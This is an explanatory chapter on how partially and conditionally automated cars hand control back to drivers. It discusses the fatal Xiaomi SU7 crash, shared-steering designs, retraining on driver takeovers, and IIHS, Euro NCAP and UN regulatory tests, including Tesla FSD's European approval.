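A minimal risk manoeuvre reduces danger without removing it. The simplest version brakes to a halt in the car's current lane. A more capable car looks for a better place, such as the hard shoulder or an emergency bay, and changes lanes to reach it. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances, but it doesn't require manufacturers to build in the ability to change lanes, and a car without that ability stops in its lane.

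A stationary car in a live motorway lane is itself a serious hazard. Suppose it stops in fog, and a driver approaching from behind at 110 kilometres an hour can see only 100 metres ahead. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, they need 139 metres to stop, so they will hit the stationary car at about 71 kilometres an hour (44 miles an hour). Hazard lights help only if the approaching driver sees them in time. The person inside the stationary car may be asleep or ill, and unable to get out.

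Reaching the shoulder has its own dangers because the car has to cross one or more lanes while slowing down, so it needs sensors that cover the traffic behind and beside it. Under the rules, it must normally wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before it starts to change lanes. It must use its indicators instead of the hazard lights while it crosses, and it should not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.7 metres per second squared. The limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0, so slightly more disturbance to others is allowed to get the car out of the way. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop partly on the lane marking.

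The fault that makes a stop necessary can also rule out the best place to stop. A car that has lost its rear sensors can't safely cross a lane of fast traffic, and one that can't detect the lane markings may be unable to locate the shoulder. Braking in the lane may then be the least bad choice, because continuing at speed would be worse. This is a reason to start looking for a stopping place early, while the sensors still work and the car has more options.

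The driver can take over at any point during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car doesn't move until somebody drives it. The driver has to restart the car before the system will work again, which should discourage drivers from sleeping and relying on the automatic stop.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

On the night of 29 March 2025, an electric Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling in eastern China. The driver and two passengers died, according to RTHK's *Xiaomi hands over data in fatal SU7 crash in Anhui* (2025), which cites the Chinese publication Caixin. The car had been travelling at 116 kilometres an hour (72 miles an hour) with Navigate on Autopilot engaged, which assists with motorway driving under the driver's supervision. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the opposite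 side of the road.

Xiaomi published a short timeline from the data it gave to the police. At 10:44:24 p.m., according to Carscoops, the system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to brake. One second later the driver took control, steering about 22 degrees to the left and applying 31 per cent of brake pressure. Global Times reports that, based on the company's log, the warning came two to four seconds before the impact. The car struck the barrier at 97 kilometres an hour.

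This driver did well by the usual measure, taking over in about one second, less than half the 2.25-second average for urgent requests in Zhang and colleagues' data. But the budget left almost no time for the manoeuvre. At 116 kilometres an hour, a car travels 64 metres in two seconds and 129 in four. Braking as hard as a dry road normally allows, at about 8 metres per second squared, it needs 65 metres to stop, plus another 32 if the driver takes a second to react.

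If the warning came two seconds before the impact, no driver who relied on it could have stopped in time. A driver warned four seconds before might just have stopped by braking fully after one second, but would have had to understand within that second that the road was blocked and that full braking was the right response. The actual driver braked partially and steered, as a driver might while still working out what lay ahead, and the car had lost only about 30 per cent of its kinetic energy by the impact.

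The driver was supposed to supervise the system, and an attentive driver might have seen the roadworks barriers before the car detected them. According to Fortune (2025), Xiaomi initially reported that the system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel. Those alerts suggest that the driver was not fully engaged, but they don't show where the driver was looking in the last few seconds. All of these figures come from Xiaomi, which has an interest in how people judge the driver's part and published them while the police were still investigating.

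The car needed to alert the driver earlier or brake much harder by itself. A better alarm would have made little difference, since the driver responded to this one almost immediately. The road crew had closed the lane before the car arrived, so a map or traffic service with that information could have prompted a takeover request well before any camera could detect the closure. At 116 kilometres an hour, one kilometre of notice would have given the driver 31 seconds.

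## Taking direction and learning from the driver's corrections

The Xiaomi driver in Anhui needed full control of the steering immediately. Drivers more often want smaller changes, such as extra room beside a lorry, a longer gap to the car in front or a different turning at the next junction. A car that is directable, in Christoffersen and Woods's sense, lets the driver make these changes without turning off the automation. The driver's corrections can also improve later driving in that car or, if the maker retrains its software on them, in every car it has sold.

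### Steering together with the system

*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) distinguishes two ways to combine a driver's steering with the system's. In haptic shared control, the driver's hands and a motor both apply force to the steering wheel, and the sum of the forces sets its angle, so the driver can feel what the system is doing. In indirect shared control, only the driver turns the steering wheel, and software adjusts the steering angle before applying it to the front wheels. This keeps the driver involved because they have to steer throughout.

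A haptic system can stay on while the driver steers and still not take direction. Lane centring acts roughly like a spring that pulls the car back to a target position $y^*$ in the lane. To hold the car at another position *y*, the driver has to apply a steady force of

$$T = k\,(y - y^*)$$

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Suppose *k* is 10 newton-metres per metre. A driver who wants to stay 30 centimetres further from a line of lorries must then push with 3 newton-metres until the last lorry is behind. If the system instead moves $y^*$ to where the driver has steered, the force drops to zero and the car stays there.

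*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that some systems resist steering so strongly that drivers complain of "fighting" them. Some carmakers have responded by making the resistance high when the driver starts to turn the wheel, then reducing it quickly as the turn continues.

The system can also adjust its steering force to the driver. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) compared manual steering, guidance of fixed strength, and guidance that varied with the muscle activity in the driver's forearm. Both attentive and distracted drivers had the lowest workload and the lowest risk of leaving the lane with the adaptive guidance. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel's movements, so a driver who shares the steering may still contribute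 little.

### Switching off or staying on

Mueller and colleagues' paper is the full account of the IIHS owner survey described earlier. When the survey ran, from August 2023 to March 2024, the four systems it covered differed in how they responded to a driver who steered within the lane.

| System | Response to steering within the lane |
|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring switched off |
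| GM Super Cruise | Lane centring stopped, and resumed only after the driver had re-centred the car and the system could detect the lane lines |
| Ford BlueCruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stayed on |

In all four, pressing the accelerator overrode the system until the driver released the pedal. Pressing the brake switched everything off, and the driver had to turn it on again.

Drivers have a reason not to correct the steering if doing so switches the system off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises an investigation of Autopilot, reports that the wheel resisted manual adjustments and that Autosteer, the lane-centring function, then deactivated. The agency concluded that this design "can discourage drivers' involvement".

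If the system switches off when the driver overrides it, either the driver or the system is steering, which should avoid confusion as long as the driver notices the change. In 111 of the 956 crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident or without knowing it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. The agency studied 55 of these in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. None of the 111 crashes was fatal, and all happened before Tesla's December 2023 recall. Crash counts also can't show how often such overrides end harmlessly.

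Owners' beliefs make this confusion more likely. Mueller and colleagues showed people a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, then asked how their own system would respond. Most owners of every brand thought it would stay on, including most Tesla and GM owners, whose systems would in fact switch off. With blended steering, the system does stay on, as people expect, so a driver who lets go of the wheel still has lane centring. But a driver who feels the system helping to steer may assume that it has also detected the swerving trailer ahead.

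The survey's evidence on engagement favours blending, but the effect is modest. Ford and Nissan owners were 36 per cent more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane on an open road, and 29 per cent more likely to say so when passing a trailer that had been swerving. The difference in hands-free driving reported earlier involves few people, since only 3 to 7 per cent of Ford and Nissan owners and 9 to 11 per cent of Tesla and GM owners said they would pass that trailer with no hands on the wheel. On the open road, the two groups hardly differed in their use of hands. Only 13 to 18 per cent of each brand's owners said they preferred to be involved in the steering at all.

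IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* recommends that lane centring respond to the driver's steering, and that cars not change lanes or overtake without the driver's input.

### Driving styles and spoken instructions

A driving-style setting changes several limits together, such as the gap to the car in front, how hard the car accelerates and how readily it changes lanes. The choice affects safety as well as comfort, because a more assertive style shortens the gap and leaves the driver less time to catch the system's errors. At 70 miles an hour, a two-second gap is 63 metres and a one-second gap is 31. The car should keep a minimum gap that no style can reduce.

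A driver can say things that a wheel and pedals can't convey, such as which driveway to enter. Tesla was working on spoken control of FSD in July 2026, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. Elon Musk had said in June that it would arrive in about three months. Owners could already change the navigation route by voice and could sometimes influence FSD's choice at a junction by signalling early.

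Spoken instructions, like spoken warnings, are slow, so the driver has to give them early. If the driver asks for a left turn at the stop sign, the software has to work out which sign the driver means. It should show the driver its interpretation before it acts, and check the instruction against the traffic and the law, as it should with the driver's answers to its questions.

### AURA, a robot that takes instructions

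*AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that can take direction from a remote operator without handing over full control. The robot drives along pavements while the operator watches the video. The operator can type a short phrase, draw a path on the picture, or set an arrow for speed and direction, and the robot handles the detailed steering. After computing each plan, the system executes it, follows an instruction from the operator, or triggers a full takeover by joystick.

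Two checks determine whether the robot needs a person. In the first, which is for collisions, software draws the planned path onto the camera image at the robot's width and marks every area the robot can't cross, such as a wall. The path fails the check if those areas cover more than 10 per cent of it. In the second, a vision-language model compares a picture of the planned path with one of the path a human operator took, and decides whether the operator should step in. The second check needs a recording of the operator's route, so it works in a test but not on a new journey.

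Ma and colleagues ran the checks on 29 recorded scenes, assuming that each takeover would last two seconds. With takeovers alone, a person would have controlled the robot for 22.4 per cent of the time. Typed instructions reduced this to 12.5 per cent, arrows to 9.1 and drawn paths to 7.7. Typed instructions therefore cut the time under human control by 44 per cent, because each intervention was shorter. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues call this 44 per cent fewer takeovers, but their detailed results show that interventions became more frequent with typed instructions, rising from about seven a minute to ten.

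The researchers then tried the robot on 16 real routes with a total length of about 2.8 kilometres. Operators controlled it for 1.73 per cent of the time, compared with 9.74 to 16.9 per cent for three rival systems. Its own driving was barely better than the best rival's, with 89.3 per cent of its autonomous time counted as valid against 89.0. (The paper also gives a figure of 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres, or one every six metres, which is hard to reconcile with so little human control and may be mislabelled.)

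The option of a small instruction could work in a car, but the collision check could not. Nearby road fills most of a camera image, so a distant obstacle covers very little of the path. On a flat road, if the visible part of the path begins at distance $d_0$ and runs far ahead, an obstacle across the lane at distance *D* covers a share of about

$$\left(\frac{d_0}{D}\right)^2$$

With $d_0$ at five metres, a stopped van reaches the 10 per cent threshold only when it is 16 metres away, a distance that a car at 70 miles an hour covers in half a second. A pavement robot moves slowly and can usually stop while it waits for help. Its operator can safely look at a screen and draw on it, but a supervising driver on a motorway cannot.

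### How software learns from a takeover

Suppose a car fails to move out for a cyclist, and the driver steers around the cyclist at the last moment. The maker can turn this correction into training data in five steps.

1. The car saves the camera images, its own planned path and the driver's actions from before and after the takeover.
2. A person or a program labels what went wrong, in this case a failure to avoid an obstacle.
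3. Engineers add the driver's path to the training data as a demonstration of what to do.
4. They retrain the model on a mixture of these examples and ordinary driving.
5. They test the new version on situations that it has not seen, including ones that the old version handled well.

Training on the driver's takeovers helps because they provide examples of recovery from the states that the system itself gets into. A model that learns only from good human driving has few examples of a car that is already too close to a cyclist, since good drivers rarely get there. After one small error, the model may be in an unfamiliar position, where it is more likely to make another. If it has a chance *ε* of going wrong at each of *T* steps and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. If it recovers at once, the expected number is $\varepsilon T$. With *ε* at 0.001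 and *T* at 100, that is about 5 bad steps compared with 0.1.

In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), Gao, Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator. A program with full knowledge of the simulated world took over for two and a half seconds whenever the driving model was about to crash, failed to slow down behind another vehicle, or got stuck. After three rounds of collecting takeovers and retraining, the model completed 73.7 per cent of its routes without a violation, up from 64.8 per cent. The average time to collision with traffic ahead rose by 12 per cent.

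Part of that extra margin came from training on the second before each takeover. The program had not yet acted, so there was no correct steering to copy. Gao and colleagues instead labelled those moments with a sentence such as "stop now to avoid a collision", and the model, which generates text before it plans a path, learned to react earlier. Results were best when takeovers made up 20 per cent of the training data, and got worse as the share grew, probably because the model began to lose what it had learned from ordinary driving.

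### When the driver's correction is a poor example

Human drivers are less consistent than Gao and colleagues' program. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers on the streets of Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording ran from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. Navigation accounted for 36 per cent of the problems, lane changes 34 per cent and obstacle avoidance 22 per cent.

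Drivers often act late, and a model that copies them learns to act late too. Ren and colleagues therefore made versions of each correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Starting early is not always right, and some of the shifted paths ran off the road, so the team added variations on the car's own plans and trained a second model to score all the candidates. They replaced the recorded path only in the last six seconds before a takeover, and only if another candidate scored clearly higher. This changed about a third of those examples.

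They then compared versions of the driving model in 587 simulated scenes rebuilt from other real takeovers. The table shows the share of scenes each version completed successfully.

| Situation | Scenes | Original model | After copying drivers | After correcting the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Junction | 189 | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61% | 79% | 82% |
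| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 41% | 39% | 51% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 43% | 64% | 72% |
| All | 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Copying the drivers helped overall but made the model slightly worse in two situations, by five scenes out of 245 in one and one out of 49 in the other. These are net figures, so a decline of five could mean that the new version fixed ten scenes and broke fifteen. Engineers therefore need to check which individual scenes the new version fails, as well as the average. The surrounding traffic in the simulation followed its recorded paths and never reacted to the car, which made the test forgiving in one respect and harsh in another.

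Takeovers that reflect the driver's taste or misjudgement mislead failure detectors, and they can also teach the car the wrong lessons. If engineers treat every takeover as the car's mistake, the fleet will learn the habits of its most nervous or impatient owners. If a driver wants more room beside lorries, that preference belongs in the driver's own settings, where the car could move its target position part of the way towards the driver's choice each evening. If each step covered 30 per cent of the remaining distance and the driver preferred a shift of 30 centimetres, the car would move 9 centimetres after the first correction and about 20 in total after the third. Small steps and a firm limit would also reduce the unpredictability that Klein and colleagues feared in adaptive machines.

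After each takeover, according to Electrek, Tesla's FSD shows a prompt asking the driver to choose a reason from "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" and "Critical", or to record a voice note instead. Since an update, the prompt no longer disappears if the driver ignores it. The categories are sensible, but the car news site ArenaEV reports that drivers often pick one at random because none fits, or to clear the screen. It also points out that the prompt appears immediately after a takeover, when the driver least needs a distraction.

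### What the missing takeovers hide

Takeover records also leave out the errors that drivers fail to notice. In 82 per cent of the 135 Autopilot crashes where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. A crash can reveal such an error, but the manufacturer may not learn of the crash. NHTSA reports that Tesla largely received data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record.

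Because an unnoticed error produces no takeover, a falling number of interventions is ambiguous. If a car makes *e* serious errors, the driver catches a share *c* of them, and *u* is the number of unnecessary takeovers, then

$$\text{takeovers} = e\,c + u \qquad \text{missed errors} = e\,(1-c)$$

The invented figures below are for 100,000 miles of driving. Takeovers halve in both of the later cases.

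| | Serious errors | Caught | Unnecessary takeovers | All takeovers | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Later, with a better car | 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Later, with a less attentive driver | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The case in the third row is a realistic worry, because IIHS found that drivers became less engaged over a month of using Volvo's Pilot Assist. Retraining can make it worse, because as drivers relax, they correct the car less often, and more of its errors enter the training data as normal driving.

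A maker can tell the two cases apart only by counting errors independently of the driver, for example by having people review a random sample of uneventful journeys alongside data on where the driver was looking. If the system makes one serious error per 10,000 miles and the car averages 40 miles an hour, reviewers would have to watch about 2,500 hours of video to find ten such errors. Software could pick out the moments most likely to contain errors, but it would tend to miss the ones the system makes with high confidence, which failure detectors also miss.

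## What cars on sale can do and what they lack

Tesla, General Motors and Ford sell the best-known Level 2 systems in the United States, and Chinese makers such as XPENG now sell theirs in Europe. Manuals, regulators' papers and independent tests show some of what these systems do for a supervising driver, but the tests lag well behind the software. IIHS's ratings of GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise date from March 2024 and cover particular cars from 2021 to 2024, and both makers may have changed their systems since. Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to early-access users in November 2026, and no independent body seems to have rated it yet.

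If NHTSA is right that every car on sale in America needs the driver's full attention, no American buyer can get a Level 3 system. So for comparison, the last column of the table below lists what UN Regulation 157 requires of any Level 3 car, rather than the record of a particular model.

### The six capabilities, system by system

"Documented" means a test or official document shows the capability working. "Partly documented" means the evidence covers only some of the capability, or shows it working poorly. "Absent" means testers checked for the capability and did not find it. "Not disclosed" means the maker has kept the information private. "Not covered" means the tests did not examine the capability, and the car may well have it.

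| Capability | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | GM Super Cruise (2023–24 GMC Sierra) | Ford BlueCruise (2021–24 Mustang Mach-E) | XPENG G9 (2025 European test) | Level 3 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing when it is likely to fail | Partly documented: some poor visibility; error counts not disclosed | Partly documented: missing lane lines | Not covered | Partly documented: blocked sensors | Required for faults and operating conditions |
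| Telling the driver | Partly documented: planned turns, degraded-vision alert; alert thresholds not disclosed | Not covered | Not covered | Partly documented: status display | Status required, confidence not |
| Knowing whether the driver is ready | Partly documented: cabin camera; 2023 version rated poor | Partly documented: rated poor | Partly documented: rated acceptable | Partly documented: hands on the wheel | Signs of an available driver required |
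| Asking for help | Partly documented: attention reminders | Partly documented: attention reminders | Partly documented: reminders; driver starts or confirms lane changes | Not covered | Takeover request required |
| Handing over or stopping | Partly documented: two of three emergency steps in 2023 | Documented: all three emergency steps | Partly documented: one of three emergency steps | Partly documented: unresponsive driver | Required |
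| Taking direction and learning | Partly documented: driving profiles; shared steering absent in 2023 | Shared steering absent | Shared steering documented; learning not covered | Partly documented: steering override | Override required, learning not |

The XPENG entries show only what Euro NCAP, Europe's new-car safety programme, examined. The car's combined scores don't show how well it did on each item. They also concern motorway assistance in a car sold in Europe, so they are weak evidence about the city-driving software XPENG sells in China.

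The documented cells are mostly in the lower half of the table, which covers behavior that a test engineer can measure by taking both hands off the wheel and timing the car's response. Testing whether a car can predict its own mistakes is much harder.

### Graded confidence and planning errors

A supervising driver would gain most from a warning that the software is about to do something wrong on a clear road. Neither IIHS nor Euro NCAP tests for such a warning, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of its owner's manual, doesn't mention one. None of the three describes a graded display of the software's confidence either, like the fading lane line in the roadworks example. A maker might have built one without announcing it, but would probably have advertised it.

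The warnings these sources do describe have other triggers, such as a covered camera, a driver who has looked away, or conditions in which the system won't run. One of these warnings is Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert, which NHTSA is examining in its visibility investigation. The alert concerns how well the cameras can see, so there is no reason for it to appear when the car misreads a clear image.

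Tesla instead asks the driver to predict the errors. Its manual page lists ten kinds of situation where the driver may have to intervene, including roadworks, debris, multi-lane turns, and any encounter with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla adds that these are only a fraction of the possibilities, and that the car can suddenly swerve "even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward". Tesla is candid about these limits, but the list covers so much ordinary town driving that it hardly helps the driver decide when to watch most closely. It may lower a driver's trust overall without improving what Kunze and colleagues call the resolution of that trust.

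This gap matters at red lights. In 2025 NHTSA began to investigate reports that Teslas with FSD engaged had run red lights or driven against the direction of traffic. According to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the agency initially identified six crashes in which a Tesla had run a red light, four of them with injuries. It plans to examine whether there was "prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond". A driver who sees the car slow normally for a junction may realise only when it pulls away that it is about to cross on red, and by then a warning about camera visibility would not help.

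Version 15 shows drivers more of what the car plans to do. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a display called Tesla Reality View, which redraws the surrounding street in real time and shows where the car plans to turn or park. A floating arrow marks the roundabout exit it has chosen. This is progress on the second capability, because a driver can catch a wrong exit before the car takes it.

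The on-screen picture is less likely to help with a sudden error. On a Model 3 or Model Y, which have no screen behind the steering wheel, the driver has to look towards the middle of the car to see it. A detailed picture may also raise trust for the wrong reason, as the display of the planned path did in the Guangzhou experiment.

### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS doesn't rate how well a system drives. Its test protocol, IIHS (2024), covers the safeguards that help people use Level 2 systems properly in motorway conditions. For a good rating, IIHS requires the following, among other things:

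- The car monitors both the driver's gaze and the driver's hands.
- It gives visual and audible warnings when the driver's attention leaves the road.
- It slows down and stops if the driver doesn't respond.
- The driver starts or confirms every automated lane change.
- Lane centring doesn't discourage the driver from steering.
- The automation won't run with automatic emergency braking or lane-departure prevention switched off.

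The timing requirements come from IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Two types of alert, such as a sound and a light, must begin within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. Before 20 seconds the car must add a third type or start slowing down, and it must start slowing within 35 seconds in any case. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 310 metres in ten seconds and more than a kilometre in 35, so these limits suit a driver who has fallen ill or asleep but are far too long for one who has missed a stopped van.

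Of the first 14 systems, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The table gives the best performer and the three American systems.

| | Lexus Teammate | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise | Tesla FSD (Beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Poor |
| Driver monitoring | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable | Poor |
| Attention reminders | Good | Good | Good | Acceptable |
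| Emergency procedures | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Lane changes | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Resuming after a stop | Acceptable | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
| Shared steering | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Safety features | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

To test driver monitoring, the engineers covered the camera, hid the driver's face, had the driver look down, and gave the driver a phone-sized foam block to hold. Both Ford systems alerted the driver at once when the face or the camera was covered, but neither detected that the driver's hands were full. When the Lexus driver looked away while holding the block, Teammate began alerts after four seconds and started an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven of the 14 systems gave no double alert in the first 15 seconds.

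Super Cruise was the only system to meet all three emergency requirements, which are to slow down in time, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive. Like FSD, it also changed lanes without input from the driver. BlueCruise met only one of the emergency requirements, but it monitored drivers better than Super Cruise and let them share the steering. The overall ratings don't show that each maker had already solved a problem that the other had not.

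Tesla's scores apply to software version 2023.7.10, which predates the December 2023 recall. Since then, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), Tesla has switched from checking for tugs on the wheel to watching the driver with the cabin camera. The camera should catch glances away from the road that a torque sensor misses, but Popa reports that owners have fooled the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens. The scores are therefore out of date, though nobody has yet shown that the new version deserves much better ones.

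### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

Euro NCAP scores the driving as well as the safeguards. Its current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). Each car receives up to 100 points for Vehicle Assistance, which is mostly about how well it controls speed and steering, and up to 100 for Driver Engagement. The lower of the two becomes its Assistance Competence score:

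$$\text{Assistance Competence} = \min(\text{Vehicle Assistance},\ \text{Driver Engagement})$$

A maker therefore gains nothing by improving the automation beyond its ability to keep the driver involved. This principle is sound, and close to the earlier argument that a better system can be more dangerous if its driver pays less attention.

Safety Backup is worth a further 100 points and covers blocked sensors, drowsy or unresponsive drivers, and collision avoidance. A total of 160 out of 200 earns a grade of Very Good, 140 Good, 120 Moderate and 100 Entry.

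Driver Engagement has four equal parts. Three of them are the information buyers receive, including the system's name; the display of the system's status; and driver monitoring. Under driver monitoring, a system that relies only on steering torque scores nothing for detecting hands. If a car normally warns a distracted driver after three seconds, it may wait no more than 4.5 seconds when the assistance is on, a much stricter limit than IIHS's ten seconds.

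The fourth part tests whether the driver can steer with the system on. At 72 kilometres an hour (45 miles an hour), the engineers move the car to within about 15 centimetres of the edge of its lane and back, as if to avoid a pothole. The car gets full marks for resistance if this takes no more than 2.5 newton-metres of torque at the wheel. It can earn another 20 points if lane centring keeps helping throughout and resumes by itself after a wider swerve.

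Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) appears to contain the latest published gradings. The table shows the sum of the two scores that Euro NCAP gave each car.

| Car | Assistance Competence | Safety Backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | 85 | 92 | 177 | Very Good |
| Toyota bZ4X | 83 | 89 | 172 | Very Good |
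| Renault 5 | 73 | 92 | 165 | Very Good |
| Kia EV3 | 74 | 88 | 162 | Very Good |
| XPENG G9 | 71 | 71 | 142 | Good |
| Mazda CX-80 | 62 | 79 | 141 | Good |
| Volvo EX30 | 62 | 72 | 134 | Moderate |
| MG ZS | 65 | 62 | 127 | Moderate |
| Tesla Model S | 30 | 94 | 124 | Moderate |

The Tesla, tested with Autopilot rather than FSD, had the best Safety Backup score and the worst Assistance Competence score. Euro NCAP objected to the name "Autopilot" and to marketing that suggested full automation. The steering also resisted the driver and then switched off. The grade depends on the sum of the two scores, so an excellent emergency system made up for much of the weakness in assistance. Under the current thresholds, a car with a perfect Safety Backup score would earn an Entry grade even if it scored nothing for engaging its driver.

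Chinese cars have had mixed results. XPENG's G9 was well balanced, but Motor1 reported that BYD's Atto 3 was rated "Not recommended" in the October 2024 round. The Mercedes C-Class was among the best in that round, although IIHS had rated the assistance in a 2022–23 C-Class poor, partly because the car had no camera watching the driver. The two organisations tested different cars and also value different things. Motor1 reports that the Mercedes scored especially well on Safety Backup because it moves to the edge of the road and stops if the driver doesn't respond.

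### What neither rating tests

Euro NCAP's test for system failure is the closest either organisation comes to testing for the first capability. Engineers cover each sensor in turn, before the drive and during it. Under the 2026 rules, they also repeat the test with half of a camera's view covered. If the assistance is on, it must switch off within two minutes, and a visual warning must appear within five. In two minutes, a car travels one kilometre at 30 kilometres an hour, the highest speed allowed in the test, but 3.7 kilometres at 110. A car could therefore earn full marks with a response too slow to help a driver who had just entered a bank of fog.

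This part of the test is worth 25 of the 200 points. The test awards no points for a car's ability to recognise that its plan is wrong when every sensor is clear. Neither organisation publishes detection rates, false-alarm rates or lead times for warnings of error.

The tests also award points for a status display that shows whether assistance is on and whether the car has detected a vehicle ahead, but not for one that shows the system's confidence in its reading of the lane or in its plan. They don't examine how well the driver understands the scene or whether the car learns anything from a correction.

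The IIHS and Euro NCAP tests almost entirely leave out town driving. IIHS tests motorway systems, and Euro NCAP's protocol covers motorways and roads between towns. Euro NCAP does award points for handling traffic lights and stop signs, but only 0.6 of a point for each. Owners use FSD on city streets, and the red-light crashes under investigation all happened at junctions.

Even so, the ratings give carmakers a reason to change the features they cover. From 2026, a car scores nothing for driver monitoring in Euro NCAP's main star rating unless it earns at least half the points for both driver monitoring and shared steering in its assisted mode. A similar rule for warnings of planning errors would require a test that nobody has designed yet. Engineers can simulate a blocked camera by covering it, but they can't easily make a particular model misjudge a junction on demand.

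### UN Regulation 171 and Tesla's approval in Europe

Type approval also protects European buyers, because a regulator must approve a system before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for Level 2 systems, under the name "driver control assistance systems". The driver remains responsible throughout and must be able to override the system. The system must check whether the driver is engaged, warn a disengaged driver in stages, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must also tell the driver when it detects that it has reached one of its limits. Makers may not describe it in a way that would mislead customers about what it can do.

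Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 system to warn the driver only about limits that it detects. If the software mistakes the stopped van for clutter, it detects no limit, so the car can fail without warning the driver and still comply with the regulation. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, a Level 3 system has to deal with the van itself until the driver takes over.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. Popa reports that the approval followed 18 months of work, 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and checks against more than 400 requirements. RDW's assessment was far more thorough than either rating programme's, but Popa also reports that it is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the requirements concerned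 warnings of planning errors, or how FSD performed on them.

The approval is provisional, and other countries can choose whether to accept it. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted it by September without testing the system themselves, and the Czech Republic had joined them by early October. Finland followed in November, according to *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026).

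Approval for the whole European Union requires a vote of its member states. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) gives the threshold as 55 per cent of countries, or 15 of the 27. They must also represent 65 per cent of the EU's population, which gives large countries more weight. Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). The vote may come on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

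The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of a single national approval. Although repeating 1.6 million kilometres of tests in 27 countries would be wasteful, the objection has more force for software than for headlights and seat belts, where mutual recognition is ordinary practice, because the software's errors depend on local signs, road layouts and habits. In its manual, Tesla asks drivers in newly eligible countries to be "extra attentive and overly cautious".

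One of Tesla's concessions during the process was an offer to rename the system, which is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The new name should also help Tesla's Euro NCAP score for Driver Engagement, because a name that contains "assist" or a variation of it earns ten points, while one that contains "self-driving" earns none.

The second concession is a lower cap on how far the software can exceed the speed limit in Europe. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved the change. Where the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, the old margin allowed 75 and the new one allows 55. A car at 75 has 1.9 times the kinetic energy of one at 55, and its driver has about a quarter less time to notice an error before the car reaches the same hazard. The first version approved for public roads had the larger margin, which reflects poorly on the original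 assessment.

### What makers promise and what they instruct

In March 2026 Tesla promoted a film of an 87-year-old with the words "FSD Supervised can give you back your freedom". In July it posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses FSD to run errands and visit her family. Elon Musk has said that the technology makes travel safer for older people. Tesla's manual still requires the driver to be "fully attentive" and ready to step in at any moment.

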